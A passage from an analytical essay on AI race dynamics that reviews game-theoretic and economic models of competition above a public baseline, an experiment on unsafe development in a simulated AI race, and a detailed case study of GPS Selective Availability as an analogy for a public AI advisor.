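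Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also consider a public project that enters the race and puts safety before speed. Such a project can improve the outcome, partly because private firms respond by becoming more careful. It could also be well suited to supply a public advisor. But the project adds another competitor to the race, and its benefit comes from its caution, so a government that pushed it to keep the public baseline at the frontier would lose much of that benefit.

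### When firms can react to each other

In Gan's model, each lab chooses one research share for the whole takeoff, so no lab can punish another for speeding up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026), Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh let firms change speed at any time. Two firms develop at speeds between 0 and 1, while the level that safety work has made safe rises at a fixed speed *g* below 1. *Pacing* means that both firms stay at that level as it rises, and racing means developing at full speed.

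A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β. When hazard is a constant λ above the safe level, there are three cases:

| Hazard | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| **λ below (1 − *g*)(α − β)** | Firms race, and lasting joint pacing is impossible |
| **λ between the two limits** | Both racing and pacing are possible |
| **λ above (1 − *g*)α** | Pacing is possible, and racing forever is not |

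The lower limit is the profit growth that the firms give up when both pace instead of race. If the hazard is below this limit, each firm does better by racing, whatever its rival does. The upper limit is the growth that one firm gives up by pacing while its rival races. If the hazard is above this limit, even a firm whose rival is determined to race gains from staying at the safe level for a while.

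Between the limits, a firm's choice can depend on what it expects its rival to do. In one of the paper's examples, a firm slightly ahead of its rival could slow down until the rival caught up. If the rival would then slow down too, the result would be permanent safety. If the rival would keep racing, the leader would earn 0.3396 by slowing down first and 0.3448 by racing at once, so it races. The difference is small, but slowing down would give up the lead for only a brief period of safety.

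Under these formulas, a free public advisor can either stop racing forever from being an equilibrium or make pacing impossible, depending on whether it reduces what a firm earns from its own capability (α) or the damage from a rival's progress (β). Let *g* = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, which puts the limits at 0.5 and 1. If the advisor lowers α to 1.5, the limits fall to 0.25 and 0.75, and racing forever is no longer an equilibrium at a hazard of 0.8. If it only lowers β, to 0.5, the lower limit rises to 0.75, and pacing becomes impossible at a hazard of 0.6.

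In the 2013 model, reducing the runner-up's loss always made the leader safer. In this model, it can make the leader less safe, because each firm's progress takes less from the other and it becomes more profitable for both to race. An advisor therefore helps more reliably by lowering the return to private capability than by only compensating firms that fall behind.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that new capability stays hidden inside a firm until the firm deploys it, after a fixed lag *L*. This lag is one way to measure a private margin in time. A firm that breaks an understanding to pace can race unobserved during the lag and build a lead of *L*(1 − *g*). By the time its rival sees this and starts racing too, it is too late to take that lead away.

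Pacing fails at any lag if the hazard is below the lower limit, and can survive any lag if the hazard is above the upper limit. Between the limits, pacing can survive lags only up to a maximum. With the values above and a discount rate of 3, that maximum is about 0.09 units of time when the hazard is 0.6 and about 0.35 when it is 0.8. The maximum rises with the hazard because firms have more to lose from starting a race, which makes them more tolerant of secrecy.

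Releasing models to the public promptly would shorten the lag, and so would disclosing their capabilities without releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing an outside evaluator in each firm, such as METR, which independently tests AI models. Rivals would learn how capable the firm's internal model was without getting the model or the method. That would make pacing easier to sustain without raising the public baseline.

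In Gan's model, monitoring how much a lab spends on safety does not slow the race, because monitoring makes no finding public and the labs cannot respond to what they learn. Real labs watch one another and change their plans, so Fudenberg and Koh are probably closer to the truth about transparency. However, they study only two firms, and in a race among seven, one firm racing in secret could lead all the others to abandon restraint.

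The models also differ on what happens when safety research improves. In Gan's model, labs respond by going faster, which cancels part of the safety gain. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress favors pacing because firms that stay within the safe level can also advance faster, so they gain less by racing. Whether an advisor that is good at safety research would calm the race may depend on whether firms can recognize a safe level and stay within it.

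### Two states

States may value winning for reasons that have little to do with customers. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organization RAND (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), models two countries that each choose a normal or an accelerated program. In this model, the first country to reach AGI gets a payoff of *A* and the other gets *B*. If both choose the same program, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other is first with probability *x*, which is below 0.5. If either accelerates, the added risk lowers both countries' payoffs by *c*.

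Accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. It is therefore worth doing when

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

If the rival has already accelerated, the country can't avoid the cost *c*, so it accelerates too. When the inequality holds, both countries accelerate, although both would prefer that neither did. When *c* is larger, both countries staying cautious is also an equilibrium, but it requires each to trust the other.

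A public advisor could change the countries' incentives by raising *B*. With *A* = 10, *B* = 2, *x* = 0.3 and *c* = 1, accelerating alone brings a gain of 1.6, which exceeds *c*, so both countries accelerate. If an advisor available to everyone raised *B* to 6, the gain would fall to 0.8, below *c*, and mutual caution would become possible. If the advisor instead added 4 to both *A* and *B*, the gain would stay at 1.6 and both countries would still accelerate. The advisor would also make no difference if the advantage that mattered were military and came from systems the public never saw.

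Before AGI arrives, countries also earn something from ordinary progress. Abraham and colleagues add this by supposing that each round ends without AGI with probability *p*. Countries that commit to one program throughout can then sustain mutual caution if

[(1 − *p*)/*p*] × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*] < *C* − *F*,

where *C* is a country's interim return when both are cautious and *F* is its return from accelerating alone. With the original payoffs and a 10 percent chance of AGI in each round, caution needs to earn only about 0.07 more per round than accelerating alone. The distant prize matters much less when most rounds end without it. Countries that expect AGI very soon have less reason to care about interim returns, and a private system that pays off immediately, for instance in cyber operations, would raise *F* and make caution harder to sustain.

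Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same payoffs and the same risks. In practice, a government may have to guess how strong its rival's private systems are and what they would be worth. In the example with *B* = 6, suppose one country believes being first is worth 16 instead of 10. It would accelerate whatever its rival did, and the rival would accelerate too because it could see this.

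## Economic theory and laboratory tests of competition above a minimum

Economists have long studied how firms compete above a guaranteed minimum. Their conclusions depend on whether the minimum mainly reduces the reward for being better or mainly reduces what a firm earns without improving. Most of this work treats faster innovation as a benefit, but if new capability is dangerous, findings that innovation speeds up are a reason for concern.

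### Minimum quality standards

Ronnen (1991), in *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition*, showed that a legal minimum on product quality can make even the best firms improve. In this model, firms pay a fixed cost that depends on quality and then compete in quality and price. When the minimum forces the low-quality firm to improve, its product becomes a closer substitute for the better one, which puts pressure on prices. The high-quality firm raises its own quality to differentiate its product again, but the gap remains narrower than before, so prices fall relative to quality and all consumers gain.

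A small example shows how large the effect might be. Consumers differ in how much they care about quality, with values *x* spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a consumer who buys quality *s* at price *p* gets *xs* − *p*. Developing quality *s* costs a firm *s*²/2, and extra copies cost nothing. Boccard and Wauthy (2004), in *Regulating Quality by Regulating Quantity*, give the resulting revenues when the better product has quality 1. For any two qualities *h* and *l*, with *h* the higher, they become

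4*h*²(*h* − *l*)/(4*h* − *l*)² for the high-quality firm and *hl*(*h* − *l*)/(4*h* − *l*)² for the other.

Each firm chooses the quality that maximizes its revenue minus its development cost:

| | No standard | Minimum of 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| **Lower quality** | 0.048 | 0.080 |
| **Higher quality** | 0.253 | 0.260 |
| **Price of the better product** | 0.108 | 0.097 |
| **Consumers who buy** | 79% | 81% |
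| **High-quality firm's profit** | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| **Low-quality firm's profit** | 0.0015 | 0.0009 |

The better firm also raises its quality, but only by about a fifth as much as the weaker one. Both firms earn less profit. If the minimum rises above about 0.096, the weaker firm can no longer cover its costs and leaves the market. The remaining firm, now a monopolist, cuts its quality to 0.25.

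Later work makes the result look fragile. Valletti (2000), in *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, assumes that firms compete over quantity instead of price, and finds that even a mild standard lowers total welfare. In Mario Pezzino's model of three firms competing over quantity, a standard raises average quality, unlike in earlier work on price competition among more than two firms, but lowers welfare if all the firms are domestic. Boccard and Wauthy also cite work by Maxwell (1998) in which standards weaken the incentive to innovate in the long run. Luca Lambertini considers whether firms with more similar products might collude instead of competing harder.

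A minimum quality standard can also keep rivals out. In Boccard and Wauthy's own model, an incumbent sells the best possible quality, 1. With no minimum, an entrant would choose a quality of 4/7 and earn 1/48 before its entry cost. A minimum of 0.8 cuts those earnings to 1/64, and a minimum of 1 cuts them to zero. *Regulatory Standards Can Lead to Predation* (Lutz, 2005) shows how a standard can help a firm with a cost advantage drive out its competitor.

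A public advisor differs from a standard because it supplies the minimum itself, possibly for free. Suppose the public gets quality *f* for free in the example above, and one private firm sells a product of higher quality *h*. Customers will pay only for the difference, so the firm's revenue is at most (*h* − *f*)/4. An extra unit of quality adds the same revenue whatever *f* is, so the firm still chooses 0.25 as long as it can make a profit. Its profit falls as *f* rises and reaches zero at *f* = 0.125, so a free product half as good as the private one ends private development.

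With two private firms, the weaker one quits much sooner, once *f* passes about 0.03. A free baseline may reduce the number of private competitors well before it discourages the leader.

### Escaping from competition

The standards literature mostly covers a single choice of quality. *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2000) instead models two firms in each industry that keep innovating. Each innovation lowers a firm's costs by a fixed proportion, and a firm that is behind must draw level before it can take the lead. Firms' research depends on how much moving up a step would increase their profit, and that increase can grow even as profits fall.

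The model measures competition by how easily customers substitute one firm's product for the other's, on a scale α from 0 to 1. Suppose each step cuts costs by a fifth and customers spend 1 in total. Profits are then:

| | Moderate competition (α = 0.5) | Perfect substitutes (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| **One step ahead** | 0.364 | 0.200 |
| **Level** | 0.333 | 0 |
| **One step behind** | 0.304 | 0 |

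Under moderate competition, a level firm gains 0.03 by moving ahead. With perfect substitutes it gains 0.20, because it was earning nothing before. Economists call this stronger incentive to move ahead the *escape-competition effect*. For a laggard, moving from moderate competition to perfect substitutes cuts the immediate gain from catching up from 0.03 to zero. Its only remaining reason to catch up is the chance to take the lead later, so intense competition can discourage firms that are behind while spurring firms that are level.

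Firms far ahead have little reason to hurry either. With perfect substitutes, a firm ten steps ahead gains only about 0.02 from another step, while a firm one step ahead gains 0.16. If a firm's only serious rival were a public AI model, raising that model from ten steps behind to one step behind would make the firm's next improvement about seven times as valuable. Aghion and colleagues cite a similar result by Mookherjee and Ray (1991), in which a dominant firm sometimes innovates sooner when its technology spreads faster to small competitors.

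#### When a baseline lifts laggards

Aghion and colleagues also study imitation, which resembles a public baseline that lets laggards catch up without doing the research themselves. Imitation shortens any lead, making it less valuable, but it brings more industries to the level state, where firms try hardest (the *composition effect*). They find that a little imitation almost always speeds up growth, except in some cases where competition is already close to its maximum. A lot of imitation always slows growth, which approaches zero as imitation increases without limit.

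A simplified version shows both effects. Let a firm be at most one step ahead. A leader earns 0.75, level firms earn 0.25 each and a laggard earns nothing. Innovating at rate *n* costs *n*²/2, firms hardly discount the future, and a laggard copies its way back to level at rate *c*. A level firm then innovates at rate √(*c*² + 1) − *c*, which gives:

| Copying rate *c* | Time spent level | Level firm's innovation rate | Laggard's innovation rate | Rate at which the frontier advances |
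|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 23% | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| **0.7** | 49% | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| **5** | 96% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.19 |

At a copying rate of 0.7, each firm tries less hard in either position than it would without copying. The frontier still advances faster, because the firms are level about twice as often. At a rate of 5, they are nearly always level, but a lead disappears so quickly that few try to gain one.

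This result supports the prediction that a baseline intensifies racing, at least when the baseline follows the frontier at a moderate distance. A baseline that followed almost at once would slow the race, because firms could get ahead but couldn't profit from it for long. Immediate publication also slows the labs in Gan's model, but there the reason is that no lab can get ahead.

### Head starts and giving up

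In the step-by-step model a laggard can always catch up with one innovation, but a laggard that has to invest enough to pass the leader may not try. Siegel (2011), in *Head Starts in Contests*, studies competitors who make investments they cannot recover. The prize goes to whoever has the highest total of investment and head start. With two competitors, a prize worth *V* and a gap in head starts of *g*, expected total spending is *V* − *g*, or zero if *g* is at least *V*.

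If the prize is worth 1 and the leader starts 0.4 ahead, the laggard must spend more than 0.4 to have any chance of winning. In equilibrium, each spends nothing 40 percent of the time. Otherwise, the laggard spends a random amount between 0.4 and 1, and the leader spends a random amount up to 0.6. Even though the laggard often gives up, it spends more on average than the leader (0.42 compared with 0.18). The laggard wins 42 percent of the time and the leader wins 58 percent.

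If a public baseline cuts the gap to 0.1, total spending rises from 0.6 to 0.9, and the leader's own spending more than doubles, from 0.18 to about 0.41. Siegel shows that a contest organizer who wants the most spending should equalize head starts completely, which raises total spending to the full value of the prize. Adding competitors can't raise it further. In Gan's model, by contrast, adding labs usually intensifies the race.

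A free public product can also discourage all firms from investing if they have to beat it and cannot build on it. Suppose two evenly matched firms compete for a prize of 1, but can win it only by offering at least the quality *f* of the public product. In equilibrium, each firm stays out with probability *f* and otherwise invests between *f* and 1, so expected total spending is 1 − *f*². At *f* = 0.5, expected spending is 0.75, and neither firm invests a quarter of the time. At *f* = 1, neither firm ever invests.

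If both firms could instead start from the public product, they would share a head start. Their spending would return to 1, and the expected quality of the best product would be 1.17 instead of 0.71. Without a public product, that expected quality would be 0.67. This calculation assumes the prize stays the same size, which is generous because a good free product would probably take some customers from the winner.

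### What people do in experiments

Laboratory experiments can vary competition while holding the technology constant, which is difficult in real industries. *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation* (Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments based on step-by-step innovation. Participants paid for research that could move their firm's technology up one step. The treatments differed in how much firms earned when they were at the same technological level, and lower earnings meant stronger competition.

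In experiments by Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues, stronger competition significantly increased research spending by level firms and reduced it by firms that were behind. Both effects match the theory. But the experiments made it less profitable to be level, while a public baseline would also make it easier to become level. The results are therefore more direct evidence for the mechanism than for any forecast about baselines.

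Research spending also differs from risk-taking. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 340 online participants completed a game in which pairs played companies in a technology race. In each round, both players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5. Unsafe also gave a higher immediate payoff, 2.4 versus 1 against a rival who chose Safe and 2 versus 0.6 against one who chose Unsafe. After five rounds, each further round ended the game with probability 0.2. The player who had gone farther won a prize of 100, and tied players split it.

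A player who won or tied could lose all its earnings from the race if it had chosen Unsafe in any round. The probability of this loss was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the treatment. Fernández Domingos and Han expected less Unsafe play at 90 percent than at 60, but found no significant difference. Participants' general appetite for risk did not predict their choices either. Players in the 10 percent treatment, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe more often than players in the other two, by about a third of a standard deviation.

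The rules help explain why the maximum mattered little. In a nine-round game, a single Unsafe choice against a rival who always chose Safe would win the whole prize by half a step. In the terms of the race models, contest sensitivity was extremely high. Even with a 90 percent maximum, the chance of a setback would be only 10 percent, so the expected payoff would be about 99, compared with 59 if both players stayed safe. A rival who copied the other player's last move could cancel the half-step lead in the next round, if the game lasted that long.

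Participants responded to each other. Among those who had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if their opponent had just chosen Unsafe. Unsafe play in the opening round was also associated with more Unsafe play later, though less strongly.

The evidence that falling behind causes unsafe play is weaker than the paper's title implies. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step of lead was associated with about 26 percent lower odds of choosing Unsafe, in a regression that controlled for the opening move. Without that control, the association was not statistically significant. After a round in which both had chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest that the player who was ahead was more likely to choose Unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han present these findings as exploratory and warn against reading them as causal.

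If the pattern holds, a baseline that kept laggards from falling far behind might remove one reason to gamble. It might also produce more close races, in which Bostrom argues a leader can't pause for safety without risking its lead. The experiment doesn't show which effect is larger, because no player had a guaranteed minimum and one player's setback never harmed the other. A direct test would give some pairs a guaranteed minimum that rises over time and make any disaster harm both players.

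### Which results carry over to AI

Training a model is expensive and copying it is cheap, which fits Ronnen's assumption that quality is a fixed cost. Ronnen's assumption of price competition fits less well. An AI company needs computing power to serve each user, and when that is scarce, companies may compete more through capacity than price, as in Valletti's model. Ronnen's effect was also small in the example above, even with price competition and only two firms. For both reasons, the effect is weak grounds for expecting a public baseline to push the frontier up.

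How much of the cost of training a firm can avoid by copying the baseline matters more. In the quality example with one private firm and a free public product, three cost assumptions lead to very different results:

| Cost of reaching private quality *h* | Best private quality when *f* = 0 | When *f* = 0.1 | When *f* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **From scratch: *h*²/2** | 0.25 | 0.25 | None |
| **Only the part above *f*: (*h*² − *f*²)/2** | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
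| **Each improvement as cheap as the first: (*h* − *f*)²/2** | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

The top row is closest to hosted access without distillation. The firm must pay to match the public model before it can sell anything better, so a good enough baseline keeps it out of the market. Open weights fit the middle row if the firm can improve them with further training, but the top row if a stronger model has to be trained from scratch. In the bottom row, improvements do not get harder as the frontier rises. Published methods, or an advisor that was very good at AI research, might have that effect. Private capability would then rise one for one with the baseline, so the private margin would never shrink.

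Of these theories, step-by-step innovation is probably the best guide to a race between established labs, because it concerns firms that already earn money and keep investing, and because experiments support its main mechanism. It suggests watching how long a private lead lasts after a baseline improves. If laggards catch up within months but the leader can still earn a lot in the meantime, a baseline could easily speed up research. Leads would stop being worth having only if the baseline followed the frontier very closely.

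The discouraging effect of a free product is harder to apply to AI, because the firms in these models earn money only from customers, while a lab can also use an internal model for its own research and a state can use one for military purposes. In the top row, the firm stops investing when *f* reaches 0.125. If owning the private model were worth an extra 0.03 to the firm, about what it would earn from customers if there were no public product, it would keep investing until the free product was almost as good as its own.

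## GPS Selective Availability and the accuracy reserved for military users

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is a free public service that the US military runs and depends on. For most of the 1990s, the military deliberately made the public signal less accurate and kept the full accuracy for itself and its allies, a practice called *Selective Availability*. The military therefore set both the public baseline and its own advantage over that baseline. The case shows how outsiders responded to this advantage and what the military did when it gave the advantage up.

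GPS was planned for civilian as well as military use from the start. Weeden (2025), a space-policy analyst at The Aerospace Corporation, traces the plan for civilian use to the 1973 memo that set up the program, and found no written order from President Reagan that changed it. Many histories nonetheless credit Reagan with opening GPS to civilians in 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course.

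Each GPS satellite broadcasts the time and a description of its own orbit. A receiver measures how long the signal took to arrive and multiplies that time by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. With a perfect clock, a receiver could fix its position from three distances. Ordinary receivers have cheap clocks, so they use a fourth satellite and solve for their own clock error along with latitude, longitude and height. Light travels about 30 centimeters in a nanosecond, so an error of 100 nanoseconds in a satellite's clock shifts the measured distance by 30 meters.

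### How the military degraded the public signal

Under Selective Availability, GPS satellites varied their clock signals irregularly, which engineers called *dither*, and broadcast slightly false orbit data. According to the US government's *GPS and Selective Availability Talking Points*, the errors varied in a way that stopped users from quickly averaging them out. The errors also followed a code, so a military receiver with the right cryptographic key could remove them completely.

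Going by the error budget in the National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995), Selective Availability accounted for about four-fifths of the military's advantage in accuracy. It typically added 24 meters of error to each distance a civilian receiver measured. The atmosphere, unintended clock and orbit errors in the satellites, and noise added smaller amounts. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the total was 25.3 meters for a civilian receiver and 4.1 for a military one. After allowing for the satellites' positions in the sky, the council put the horizontal error at 101 meters for civilians and 16 for the military. Without Selective Availability, the same calculation gives about 33 meters for civilians. Most of the remaining gap came from the upper atmosphere, which delays the signal by an amount that military receivers could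 work out by comparing two frequencies.

Official accuracy figures are easy to misread because they use different statistics. *Minimum Performance Capabilities* required half of military positions to fall within 16 meters in three dimensions, and 95 percent of civilian positions to fall within 100 meters in two dimensions. The National Research Council reported Defense Department figures that can be compared directly, using two statistics. The *circular error probable* (CEP) is the radius within which half of all horizontal positions fall. About 95 percent of positions fall within *2 drms*, which is twice the root-mean-square horizontal error.

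| | Civilian, CEP | Military, CEP | Civilian, 2 drms | Military, 2 drms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **With Selective Availability** | 42 m | 8 m | 100 m | 21 m |
| **Without it** | 13 m | 8 m | 30 m | 21 m |

The military columns stay the same because Selective Availability never added error to keyed receivers. Ending it would cut the military's accuracy advantage from 79 meters to 9 on the 2 drms measure.

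When the military ended Selective Availability in May 2000, civilian accuracy improved more than one would expect from these figures. At a reference station in Kentucky, the radius containing 95 percent of positions fell from 45.0 meters to 6.3, according to *Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability*. The station's two-frequency receiver was better than what most civilians owned. The Department of Defense (2001) was more cautious, tightening its formal standard for civilian service from 100 meters to 36. By 2016, good single-frequency receivers were accurate to within about 2.2 meters 95 percent of the time, according to *GPS Accuracy*.

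### How outsiders removed the error

Civilians had found a way around Selective Availability long before the military switched it off. *Differential GPS* uses a station at a precisely surveyed position. Suppose the station calculates from the broadcast orbit that a satellite is 21,000,000 meters away, but measures 21,000,030 meters from the satellite's signal. The station broadcasts a correction of minus 30 meters for that satellite. A ship some distance away measures 21,020,045 meters to the same satellite, subtracts 30 and uses 21,020,015. It does the same for every other satellite in view. The correction works whether the 30 meters came from the atmosphere or from the Pentagon, as long as the ship and the station have the same error.

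A clock error affects all users equally, but the effect of an orbit error depends on the user's location, so corrections for it get worse with distance from the station. Wide-area systems solve this by using many stations and sending a separate orbit correction for each satellite. Dithering the satellite clocks also made corrections go out of date quickly. The National Research Council calculated that, without dithering, the clocks are stable enough that a clock correction would stay accurate to 0.2 meters for 22 minutes.

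Differential systems were typically accurate to within 1 to 7 meters. The council found that commercial and government services already provided accuracy close to 1 meter in the United States and most of the populated world. A surveyor who subscribed to one could determine position more accurately than a soldier using a keyed receiver alone.

Some of the corrections came from the US government. The Coast Guard broadcast them to ships, and the Federal Aviation Administration was developing the Wide Area Augmentation System to broadcast them to aircraft by satellite. Even the Army Corps of Engineers, part of the Defense Department, planned a system. As Weeden puts it, one federal agency was running a program to undo another's. By 2000, the Transportation Department was investing $100 million to $120 million a year in such systems. Selective Availability was not the only reason for them, since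 aircraft also need a warning when a satellite fails, and some need accuracy of a meter or less.

The Defense Department defended Selective Availability by arguing that an enemy would find the basic civilian signal much easier to use than differential corrections, and that US forces could jam or destroy the stations broadcasting the corrections. The National Research Council disagreed, arguing that an enemy able to build GPS-guided weapons could also set up a small station in less than an hour and broadcast in short bursts that would be hard to detect. Pace, Frost and colleagues (1995) warned in *The Global Positioning System*, a RAND study for the White House, that corrections from a neutral country's civilian network could also reach a war zone, especially at night, when radio signals at the usual frequencies travel farther. In their simulation of Northeast Asia, 13 transmitters covered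 large areas. Attacking such transmitters could widen the war and endanger the ships that relied on them.

### The Gulf War

On March 25, 1990, the US military introduced Selective Availability, which added error to the civilian GPS signal. Iraq invaded Kuwait in August, and in September the military set the added error to zero. It did not restore the error until July 1, 1991. Civilians therefore had access to the reserved accuracy throughout the Gulf War, the first major war after Selective Availability began.

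The National Research Council attributed this to a shortage of military receivers. US forces instead bought and used more than 9,000 civilian receivers from companies such as Magellan and Trimble, according to Nextgov's *Found in Space* (1998). These receivers had no decryption keys, so Selective Availability would have made positions less accurate for the troops it was supposed to favor. To keep its accuracy advantage over Iraq, the military would have had to give up much of the benefit of GPS to its own forces.

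Iraqi forces with civilian receivers could have used the same improved signal. But Pace and colleagues argued that a military needed training, equipment and a doctrine for combining GPS with other systems to exploit GPS fully, and that the few countries able to do so soon were nearly all US allies.

### Ending the practice

By 1995 the National Research Council had concluded that the strategy of relying on Selective Availability "will ultimately fail". In March 1996 the White House announced that it intended to end the practice within a decade and would give the armed forces time to prepare. The forces were ready four years later, and after a 14-month review by the military's joint staff, President Clinton announced the end of the practice on May 1, 2000. The satellites stopped adding the error at about 04:05 Universal Time the next morning.

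Officials explained the timing at the White House's *Press Briefing* (2000). Arthur Money, an assistant secretary of defense, said the one condition had been a proven ability to deny GPS to an enemy within a limited area. The final test took place that February. Money would not describe the method, but said jamming GPS in the Balkans, for example, would not affect users in Berlin or Athens.

This was an official account of a popular decision, and it may leave out other pressures. When a reporter asked about competing systems abroad, James Baker of the Commerce Department said they were not really a driver. Weeden, however, describes a national-security motive behind the 1996 policy: if everyone relied on accurate, free GPS, other countries would have less reason to build their own systems, and the United States might keep control over satellite navigation worldwide. Both accounts could be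 right if foreign competition shaped the policy and military readiness determined the date.

The military gave up its accuracy advantage only after it had found another advantage to replace it. It could also have restored the error, which had been set to zero in software but which the satellites could still add. In September 2007 President Bush accepted a Defense Department recommendation to stop buying satellites with this capability, as the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2007) announced. The next generation, GPS III, would not have it. Users no longer had to rely only on a promise that the public service would stay accurate, although they still relied on the United States to keep broadcasting.

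### Why other countries built their own systems

A 1995 National Research Council study suggested that ending Selective Availability could improve foreign acceptance of GPS and perhaps forestall competing systems. Pace and colleagues agreed that Selective Availability could speed up the development of competitors, but they were less hopeful about the effect of ending it because they judged that foreign users worried mainly about the Defense Department's control of GPS.

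Europe is a useful test because it debated building its own system both before and after Selective Availability ended. The European Commission's *Galileo* (1999) proposed spending €2.2 billion to €2.9 billion on a new constellation while Selective Availability was still in force. The Commission's first concern was the risk to sovereignty and security if safety-critical navigation lay outside Europe's control, though it also complained about performance, including gaps in coverage. It feared that a monopoly supplier might start charging high fees, and that European firms would lose out in a market it expected to reach €40 billion by 2005. The Commission had looked into joint development with the United States, but the United States was not willing to share control, mainly for military reasons.

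The same concerns persisted after the accuracy problem had gone. A Commission note from January 2002, reprinted in Times Higher Education's *Response to US action on frequencies to be used by Galileo* (2002), argued that without Galileo, Europe would "lose our autonomy in defence" over the next 20 to 30 years. It also warned of an American monopoly in navigation equipment.

These documents come from an institution asking for money, so they are not neutral evidence of motive. Galileo was also an industrial project. EUR-Lex's *Satellite navigation* records that the estimates behind the proposal included 20,000 jobs from developing the system, and sovereignty may have been an easier argument to make to governments. But neither the industrial motive nor sovereignty depended on Selective Availability, and Europe went ahead with Galileo after it ended.

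Selective Availability probably still did some harm to American interests. In 1995 the journalist Ramon Lopez reported that a study for Congress had found that the practice "sustains foreign doubts" about whether the United States would keep offering GPS to the world. Weeden adds that Washington had earlier blocked both an international system and European participation in GPS, and that its later efforts to talk Europe out of Galileo only strengthened support for the project. Sharing control of GPS might have done more than better accuracy to keep Europe within the system, but the US military would have had to accept a foreign veto over a system its weapons used.

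China launched the first satellites of its BeiDou system in late 2000, also after Selective Availability had ended. China had an obvious military reason not to depend on GPS, since the United States had just announced that it could deny the signal in any region where it was fighting, but the timing does not prove a motive. Russia's GLONASS dates from the Soviet period, so it is not a response to Selective Availability. India and Japan later built regional systems.

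Civilian users benefited from this duplication. Phones can now combine signals from several constellations, so they find their position faster and more accurately and have a backup if one system fails. The public baseline is higher than the United States alone would have made it, and no single government can withdraw it. If one company or state controlled a public AI advisor, rivals with free access to it might likewise want their own, because the owner could cut them off when they needed it most.

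### Where the military margin moved

After 2000, the main advantage reserved for military users was the ability to keep using GPS when an enemy could not, rather than greater accuracy. In 1995 the National Research Council had proposed that US forces jam the civilian frequency in a war zone and navigate with encrypted signals on another frequency. At the time, this would have caused trouble for US forces too, because their receivers usually locked on to the civilian signal first and used it to find the military one. The council therefore wanted receivers that could pick up the encrypted signal directly.

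The military later developed a separate signal, *M-code*, that would let it jam civilian signals in an area without disrupting its own operations. Europe then planned to put Galileo's encrypted government service on the same frequencies. According to Weeden, this plan appealed to the Europeans because they could call their service jam-proof, since the United States could not jam it without also jamming M-code. In December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defense, wrote to European defense ministers to object. According to SpaceDaily's *US Warns EU Above Galileos Possible Military Conflicts*, he argued that the overlap would make it harder to both protect GPS in a crisis and deny similar capabilities to an enemy. The two sides settled the dispute in 2004, when Europe agreed to move its signal so that it did not directly overlap M-code, and both agreed to make their civilian signals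 work together.

This outcome fits the prediction that competition moves to whatever the public baseline lacks. The United States gave civilians nearly all the accuracy it had reserved, then competed with its allies over secure access. If a public AI advisor gave answers as good as those of private models, the owners of those models might likewise look for an advantage in speed, reliability or the number of copies they could run.

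The new margin also left civilian users more vulnerable to attack. The civilian signals of different systems are now close together in frequency, so an attacker can jam them all at once without jamming military signals. Weeden argues that the Defense Department had a reason not to strengthen the civilian signals against attack, because it wanted to be able to deny GPS to enemies. US export controls also restrict sales of receivers that resist jamming and *spoofing*, the broadcasting of false signals. By 2024, spoofing was affecting more than 1,500 flights a day, mostly near conflicts in the Middle East, the Black Sea and Russia.

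Selective Availability had deliberately made the public service worse. This later weakness was partly a side effect of cooperation and slow upgrades, so the military's margin does not account for all of it. Rival systems have meanwhile improved. A US government advisory board warned in 2024 that Galileo and BeiDou had more advanced services than GPS and better protection against jamming and spoofing.

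### How far the comparison with AI goes

Extra accuracy soon stops being useful. If errors scatter evenly in all directions in the usual bell-shaped pattern, the chance that a weapon lands within a distance *R* of its aim point is

1 − 2^(−(*R*/*c*)²),

where *c* is the circular error probable. Using the Defense Department's figures, and counting only navigation error, the chances are:

| Weapon must land within | Civilian with Selective Availability (*c* = 42 m) | Civilian without it (*c* = 13 m) | Military (*c* = 8 m) |
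|---|---|---|---|
| **5 m** | 1% | 10% | 24% |
| **30 m** | 30% | 98% | Over 99% |
| **100 m** | 98% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

At 100 meters the degraded signal was already good enough, and at 30 meters the military's remaining advantage after 2000 was tiny. Pace and colleagues reached similar conclusions with a more detailed model of cruise missiles. Selective Availability protected small, hardened targets but did little for airfields and ports. It did almost nothing against nuclear, chemical or biological warheads, which could miss by hundreds of meters and still be effective. Most of the military value came from the basic signal that everyone already had.

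The United States therefore gave up fairly little by raising the public baseline. An AI developer may have to give up much more. On some tasks, such as answering routine questions, a better model cannot improve on a correct answer. But in research or cyber operations, a stronger model may solve problems that a weaker one cannot, and it is not obvious at what point further improvement stops being valuable.

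Users of a weaker AI model cannot recover the missing capability as easily as ships recovered their accuracy. Differential GPS worked because Selective Availability added an error to a good signal, and a station at a known position could measure that error. In a staged release, a company withholds a stronger model for a time, and the weaker one has no added error that outsiders could subtract. Outsiders can distill the stronger model only once they have access to its answers.

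The most important difference from GPS is that an AI developer can use its private model to build a stronger one, and its competitors can use the public model to catch up. Better positioning does not help anyone build better satellites. Europe and China could use GPS for years without getting closer to a constellation of their own, and the US military's extra accuracy did not speed up the next generation of GPS.

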